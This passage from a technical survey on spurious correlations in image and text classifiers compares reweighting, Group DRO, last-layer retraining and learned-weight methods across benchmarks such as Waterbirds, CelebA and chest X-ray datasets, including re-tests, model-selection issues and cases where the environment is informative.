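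A separate comparison on CelebA used tuned settings and networks that again fitted every training example. Worst-group accuracy was 43.1% for cross-entropy, with or without weights, and 53.3% for the weighted polynomial loss. Group DRO reached 60.4% with cross-entropy and 66.5% with the polynomial loss. From Zhai and colleagues' theorem, one might expect Group DRO to give no gain with cross-entropy, so the theorem's assumptions of idealised networks and unlimited training time seem to leave out something important. Cutting the groups to equal size gave 72.1%, although this varied widely between runs.

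### Stopping early or regularising strongly

Early stopping is the simplest fix. With cross-entropy and the usual weights, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points on CelebA and 4.7 on cats and dogs. On CelebA, it beat the polynomial loss with full training, so the polynomial loss is mainly useful to someone who has a reason to fit every example. Early stopping requires validation data that can represent the test set. Wang and colleagues chose the stopping point by validation accuracy, weighted to match the test set.

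Strong L2 regularisation works for a similar reason, because it keeps the scores small. Sagawa and colleagues found that it improved worst-group accuracy in large models but lowered average accuracy, and that it had little effect in small models. Zhai and colleagues' result suggests that some training accuracy must be lost, because a penalty too weak to affect the fit is also too weak to preserve the effect of the example weights.

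### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. Even a network trained without conflicting images reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the original test images.

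This suggests that much of the problem lies in the last layer, which combines the learned features into a score. Their method, deep feature reweighting, discards that layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy with that set drawn from either the training data or the validation data.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Last layer, training data | Last layer, validation data | Group DRO |
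|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, the new layer has 2,048 features and is trained on only about 500 images, so it can fit them all, and weighting the images might make little difference, as with a whole network. Instead of weighting, Kirichenko and colleagues balance the groups by deleting images, average ten layers trained on different random selections, and add a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%.

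Memorisation probably explains why retraining the last layer works less well with training data than with validation data. The network has already fitted the rare training examples, so their features may differ from those of new examples in the same groups. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept the minority groups out of the first round of training and used them only to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy with training data rose from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments, but barely changed on Waterbirds.

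Hill and colleagues considered a related explanation. A network can map all training examples of a class to nearly the same point, which leaves little for a new layer to learn, while the features of held-out data remain spread out. They found instead that retraining succeeds mainly because the held-out data have better group balance. Balance cannot explain the gap between the two retrained columns above, because Kirichenko and colleagues balanced both sets. But balanced data are valuable in themselves, since fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced Waterbirds validation images alone gave 89.3%.

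The method also depends on good features. Without ImageNet pretraining, it reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, though it reached 85.0% on CelebA, which has far more training images. It recovered the stable feature less well when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly and was much simpler than the task, as when each photograph of a car or truck was paired with a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched its class.

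Average accuracy on Waterbirds, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This drop is consistent with *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and loss on data like the training data.

### Learning the weights in an outer loop

Instead of deriving weights from a formula, one can search for weights that produce a good classifier. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, do this with a method called MAPLE:

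min over w of R(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σ_i w_i loss_i(θ)

The inner loop trains a network from a random start on the weighted data. The outer loop measures a criterion R on validation data, such as the IRM penalty plus the average loss, or the average loss on the worst fifth of the examples. It then adjusts the example weights to lower R, and the two loops repeat. Tracing how each weight affects all of training would take a lot of computation, so Zhou and colleagues trace its effect only through the last step. An example's weight rises if a step on that example would lower R. They also limit how many examples keep a weight above zero, which reduces the computation in the inner loop.

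MAPLE, using the worst-fifth criterion and no group labels on the training data, reached worst-group accuracy of 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. On CelebA, blond men's share of the total weight rose from under 1% to about 20%. The gain was larger on CIFARMNIST, which combines photographs with digits as the spurious attribute. Ordinary training reached 39.5% accuracy there, IRM 51.3%, and MAPLE with the IRM criterion 82.9%, close to the 83.7% from training without the spurious attribute.

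MAPLE ends with ordinary training on weighted data, where the weights should make no difference in the long run, according to Zhai and colleagues' theorem. MAPLE may still work because some examples get zero weight, which amounts to deleting them. Training also stops after a finite time, so the long-run result may not apply.

Zhou and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for a linear model with unlimited data, provided that every combination of label, stable feature and spurious feature can occur. For finite data, they bound how far the criterion on new data can exceed its best possible value. Apart from any error in the search itself, the excess is at most

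M √(2 ln(2|W|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of validation examples, |W| the number of possible sets of weights, δ the chance that the bound fails, and M the most that R can change if one replaces all the validation data. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, which Zhou and colleagues present as the advantage of searching over weights. But the number of possible sets of weights is enormous. If a tenth of the data is for validation and each training example can have just two possible weights, the bound is already more than 3.5M, too large to guarantee anything.

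## Re-tests on milder, scarcer and real-world data

Most of the accuracies above come from the people who invented each method. They usually tested on data with one strong shortcut, and many used group labels or unbiased test images to choose their final model. Other researchers have since re-tested several of the methods without group labels, with weaker or rarer shortcuts, or with very few examples.

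### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each method, they tried 16 random settings, then used the best one to train again from three random starts. They trained more than 10,000 models in all.

They distinguish four ways in which training and test data can differ. Write *s* for the stable features and *b* for the spurious attribute. By Bayes' rule,

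p(y | s, b) = [p(s | y) / p(s)] · [p(b | y, s) / p(b | s)] · p(y)

Yang and colleagues treat the first factor as fixed. With a spurious correlation, the second factor is far from one in training but equals one in the test. Class imbalance changes the third factor, because some labels are much rarer in training than in the test. With attribute imbalance, some attribute values are rare in training. In attribute generalisation, the test contains values that never occur in training, such as a new background.

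Inverse probability weights correct for the second factor. When it is not conditioned on *s*, this factor becomes p(b | y)/p(b), the reciprocal of the stabilised weight. For waterbirds on land it is 0.068, which gives the weight of 14.7 found earlier (1/0.068). However, weights cannot supply a background that is missing from the training set.

The table gives worst-group accuracy when no method had group labels for training or model selection. Class weighting gives each example a weight of one over its class size. CheXpert and CXRMultisite are chest X-ray datasets.

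| Dataset | Ordinary | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Class weighting | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 69.6% | 73.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 42.2% | 51.0% | 59.3% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 57.3% | 65.1% | 64.2% | 63.8% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 13.7% | 60.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
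| CXRMultisite | 50.1% | 50.1% | 57.9% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 59.9% | 52.9% | 60.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% |

Learning from Failure (LfF) beat ordinary training on only two of the 12 datasets. Just Train Twice (JTT) beat it on seven, but by less than a point on three of them. Class weighting, which has no step for finding a shortcut, had a higher average than either. Last-layer retraining did best, although the balanced validation images probably contributed a lot to its 89.0% on Waterbirds.

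Across all 20 methods, Yang and colleagues found consistent gains where spurious correlation or class imbalance was the main problem. They found little improvement under attribute imbalance, and worse results than ordinary training when the test data had new attribute values. They count MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance because few of its hypotheses contain a negation. No method raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by more than half a point.

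They also balanced the data separately for a network's feature layers and its final classifier. Balancing only for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but made no difference under attribute imbalance. Balancing only for the feature layers raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it in the other three cases. This agrees, but only for some kinds of shift, with Kirichenko and colleagues' view that ordinary training often gives a network the features it needs. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections also helped consistently.

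### Chest X-rays

Weighting can have very different results in medicine, as the two X-ray collections in the table show. CheXpert has 167,093 training images, but only 506 are in the smallest group. Yang and colleagues found imbalanced classes and attributes in it, but no strong spurious correlation. A bias model therefore has no strong shortcut to learn, and its errors may mainly reflect how hard an X-ray is to read. LfF lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 13.7%, while class weighting raised it to 73.7%.

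CXRMultisite does have a spurious correlation, along with both kinds of imbalance. Of its 338,134 training images, 88.5% belong to one group, and the smallest group has 574. LfF made no difference, JTT gained almost eight points, and class weighting gained more than 11. So even with a spurious correlation present, the simplest weights did better than those based on a first model's errors.

Yang and colleagues found that models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which matters in diagnosis. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A classifier that detects 60 of them and raises 45 false alarms has a precision of 57%. If new weights let it detect 80 but also increase the false alarms to 180, its precision falls to 31%.

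### Choosing a model with group labels

Methods such as LfF and JTT need no group labels for the training data, which their inventors present as the main advantage. But someone still has to choose the settings and when to stop training, and Liu and colleagues, for example, used group-labelled validation data for this. Although the loss doesn't use these labels, choosing one of many trained models this way is hidden supervision, because it rules out models that rely on the shortcut.

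Recent papers acknowledge this reliance on group labels more openly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies JTT and EIIL as supervised by validation groups, separately from unsupervised methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares, including those that train without group labels, depend on them to choose the final model.

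Published results differ depending on whether group labels were used. *SAGE* (2026) lists LfF among the methods that use validation group labels, with a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. Yang and colleagues got 75.0% and 53.0% without any group labels. For JTT on CelebA, Liu and colleagues reported 81.1%, while Yang and colleagues got 48.3%, which is lower than ordinary training.

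The missing labels probably do not explain the whole gap. When Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy (accuracy on the class the model handles worst) instead of using validation group labels, they lost less than two points on average. Differences in tuning, to which JTT is sensitive, may explain the rest.

They tested several such criteria on six datasets, always using them to decide when to stop training. Stopping by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points lower than at the best possible stopping point. Stopping by overall accuracy reduced it by 15.0 points on average, and by as much as 30.9 on CheXpert. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy where there are no group labels.

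Whether worst-class accuracy works as a substitute depends on the validation data. On Waterbirds, Kumar's classifier with ordinary training correctly classified 93.6% of waterbirds on water and 57.3% of those on land, while the one trained with equal sampling of the groups got 91.9% and 85.8%. If half of the validation waterbirds are on land, as in the standard set, accuracy on waterbirds is 75% for the first classifier and 89% for the second, so selecting by worst-class accuracy gives the right one. If 95% of them are on water, as in the training set, the accuracies are 91.8% and 91.6%, and the classifier that relies on the background would be selected by a narrow margin. This may be why using worst-class accuracy led to a larger loss on CelebA, 5.0 points, than on the other five datasets, since blond men are rare in its validation set too.

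### How much of the data carries the shortcut

In Waterbirds, every image has a background that strongly suggests one label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, ask how common such data are outside benchmarks. (They are a different group from the Kuang and colleagues who proposed stable prediction.) They measure each value of the spurious attribute separately. Its bias magnitude is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label's overall distribution and its distribution among examples with that value:

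magnitude(b) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / p(y | b) ]

The ratio inside the logarithm is again the stabilised weight. On Waterbirds, the magnitude is 0.43 for land and 0.96 for water. The bias prevalence of a dataset is the share of its examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ p(b), over all b with magnitude(b) > θ

With θ = 0.1, both backgrounds count as biased, so Waterbirds has a prevalence of 1, like the usual benchmarks. Kuang and colleagues calculated a prevalence of only 0.08 for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 0.15 for COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' risk scores known for its racial bias.

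A rare attribute value makes low prevalence almost unavoidable. Suppose 60% of the people in a photo collection are men, 8% of the photos contain a skateboard, and 90% of those show a man. The share of men among the remaining photos is then 57.4%, close to the overall 60%. The magnitude is 0.31 for photos with a skateboard and 0.001 for those without, so the prevalence is 0.08. Kuang and colleagues prove that, with two labels and two attribute values, both attribute values can be strongly biased only if the attribute and the label are split in about the same proportions. Some real data meet this condition. In the CelebA portraits, heavy make-up and gender are related much as label and background are in the benchmarks.

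### Examples without any shortcut

A photo without a skateboard is neither bias-aligned nor bias-conflicting. Kuang and colleagues call such examples bias-neutral, and they are especially useful for training because the shortcut doesn't predict their label. Error-based weights tend to treat them as bias-aligned. When most examples are neutral, a bias model can lower its loss on them only by learning the task. If it gives a neutral image's label a probability of 0.95 while the main classifier gives it 0.6, LfF's weight for that image is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.51), or about 0.09, so the main classifier learns little from it.

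To measure the damage, Kuang and colleagues built three versions each of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. In the first, all ten colours or corruptions indicate a class with 98% reliability. In the second, only one colour or corruption does. In the third, all ten do, but with 50% reliability. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test data. "Filtered" means LfF with Lee and colleagues' method of removing conflicting images from the bias model's training set, and "repaired" means LfF with the change described below.

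| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary | LfF | LfF, filtered | LfF, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Ten colours, 98% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 68.0% |
| Colored MNIST | One colour, 98% | 89.8% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 89.1% |
| Colored MNIST | Ten colours, 50% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Ten corruptions, 98% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 36.6% | 41.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | One corruption, 98% | 65.1% | 54.1% | 54.0% | 63.1% |
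| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Ten corruptions, 50% | 64.3% | 55.4% | 54.0% | 62.8% |

LfF helped only in the first version of each dataset, which resembles the data its inventors used. With a single biased colour, it lowered the score on Colored MNIST by over 26 points. Kuang and colleagues describe the 50% versions as low in prevalence too, but their formula gives every colour in them a magnitude of 0.37, so the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 would be 1. Those versions are better read as a test of weak bias than of rare bias.

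The proposed fix, Debias in Destruction, destroys the target feature in each example before passing it to the bias model. It cuts images into square patches and shuffles them. A shuffled 6 keeps its colour but loses its shape, so the bias model can learn the link between red and 6 but little about the digit's shape. Its loss on neutral images stays high, so those images keep their weight. The main classifier still trains on intact images. For text, the method shuffles the words, which removes most of the meaning but keeps words like "not".

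The repair recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, including on fully balanced Colored MNIST, but when bias is rare or weak, the repaired LfF never beats ordinary training on average. With one biased colour, it is more accurate than ordinary training on conflicting images (90.5% against 85.3%), but less accurate on aligned images (83.0% against 99.3%) and slightly less accurate on neutral ones. It would therefore suit someone who cares mainly about conflicting images.

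The user also has to know what kind of feature to destroy and how thoroughly. For hair colour in portraits, Kuang and colleagues removed the colour instead of shuffling patches. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one biased corruption, shuffling patches 8 pixels wide raised LfF's accuracy by about nine points. Patches 2 or 4 pixels wide raised it by little more than one point, and patches 16 pixels wide lowered it slightly. Choosing the patch size again requires suitable validation data.

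Adding the repair to JTT raised worst-group accuracy on three real datasets, from 73.1% to 81.6% on CelebA, from 59.5% to 65.9% on CivilComments, and from 73.0% to 75.7% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is still just below the 76.4% from ordinary training. That baseline is about nine points higher than Liu and colleagues', which leaves less for any method to correct.

### Two validation images per rare group

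Scarce data are a further difficulty, especially in medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods with 800 training and 200 validation images per dataset. In the symmetric design, the attribute matched the label in 98% of each class, leaving two rare groups. In the asymmetric design, it matched in 98% of one class and was evenly split in the other, leaving one rare group. The validation set had the same bias as the training set, so each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images.

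Two of the five methods, Group DRO and retraining the last layer on equal groups, appear earlier. Delzer and Bender ran each twice, once with the true groups and once with groups found by SpRAy. SpRAy records which internal features contributed to each prediction and clusters images with similar records. A person then inspects and labels the clusters.

The table gives test accuracy averaged over the four groups. In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differ in tint, and the label is whether cancer is present. Follicles has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their maturity. Delzer and Bender applied the sampling scheme to every dataset except Follicles, whose smallest group has 93 training images.

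| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, found groups | Last layer, true groups | Last layer, found groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% |

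Found groups usually gave smaller gains than true groups, and the averages understate the risk of using them. On Camelyon17, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with the true groups but lowered it to 38.6% with the found ones. SpRAy worked well only on Squares, which has plain backgrounds. Among portraits labelled by smiling, only 20% of the images it put in one rare group belonged there. When gender was the shortcut, it sorted the portraits by background colour instead, and Delzer and Bender could not get usable groups.

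Group DRO did slightly better on symmetric Squares with found groups than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such unexpected results to tuning. A group with two validation images can have a measured accuracy of only 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that classifies 60% of the group correctly has a 36% chance of getting both images right, and one that classifies 90% correctly has a 19% chance of missing at least one. Measuring a group's accuracy to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 images from that group, so if the group makes up 1% of the data, the validation set needs about 10,000 images.

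On Follicles, selecting by validation accuracy missed a better version of a method that removes the shortcut's direction from a network's internal representation. The selected version reached 76.6% accuracy on the test, while one that differed in a single setting would have reached 81.1%. With found groups, the ranking of another method's versions on the validation data had no visible relation to their ranking on the test.

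Delzer and Bender did not test LfF, JTT or any other method that infers weights from a bias model. Their finding about tuning still applies to those methods, because they also have settings to choose, such as the length of JTT's first round. Their results are also relevant to networks that fit every example. In most cases, the network already correctly classified all 32 images used to retrain its last layer, so those images produced almost no gradient. On Follicles, the network classified only 81.6% of the 372 images correctly before retraining, and retraining gained ten points.

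Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best average accuracy in six of nine tests. It alters training images until the network changes its prediction. If a judge decides that the true class hasn't changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This creates the missing combinations instead of weighting the few that exist, so the method can work without overlap. However, the comparison favours it, both because Bender helped invent it and because the judge, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the shortcut.

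### When the environment is worth keeping

All this assumes that a classifier should ignore the environment. Suppose reeds hide most of a bird and, judging by the visible part, it is 60% likely to be a waterbird. If 85% of waterbirds and 15% of landbirds in the new location appear on water, a water background raises that probability to 89%. A classifier trained on perfectly balanced data cannot learn to use the background this way, because the background carried no information about the type of bird in its training set.

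*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) analyses this kind of case for numerical predictions. Suppose the outcome is *u* + *c* plus noise, where *c* is an observed cause and *u* an unobserved one. A spurious variable, *x* = *u* − *c* plus noise, has no effect on the outcome but carries information about *u*. If *u*, *c* and the two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1, predicting from *c* alone gives an average squared error of 2. Using *x* as well lowers the error to 1.5, as long as the relation between *x* and *u* holds.

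If a new environment adds noise with a variance of 16 to *x*, for example through a worse measuring device, the model that uses *x* has an error of 5.5, while the other stays at 2. The two models have equal error when the added variance is 2. Zuo and Wang's method learns from several training environments when to use such variables. It then decides whether to use them in each new environment based on information from unlabelled data, such as the variance of *x*.

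In a test on hourly bicycle rentals predicted from the weather, with each day treated as an environment, the method had an average squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares. Another method, which uses only variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, found no such variables, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4. A model whose coefficients could all change from day to day had the lowest error, 30.4. On census incomes from different US states, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between groups of states.

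The case for discarding the environment is strongest where its relation to the label may reverse. If landbirds began to appear mostly on water instead, the half-hidden bird would have only a 21% probability of being a waterbird. A classifier that still relied on the old relation would estimate 89%, and one that ignored the background would estimate 60%. Two-colour Colored MNIST has such a reversal, and ordinary training scored under 15% on it. Zuo and Wang cite Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their test data leave the spurious correlation intact.

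Unlabelled data are not always enough to determine which case applies. If the extra variance of 16 comes from *u* rather than *x*, the observed variables *c* and *x* have the same distribution as before. But the error is now 18 without *x* and 5.5 with it, so dropping *x* is wrong. Zuo and Wang prove that no rule based on the unlabelled variables can choose correctly in both cases. Their method also cannot learn when to drop a variable if its relation to the outcome held in every training environment.

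Knowing where the correlation comes from can help. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data, and notes that which features are relevant depends on the task. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so the background may remain useful at a new lake. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds has no such basis, and the correlation may reverse in another photographer's pictures.
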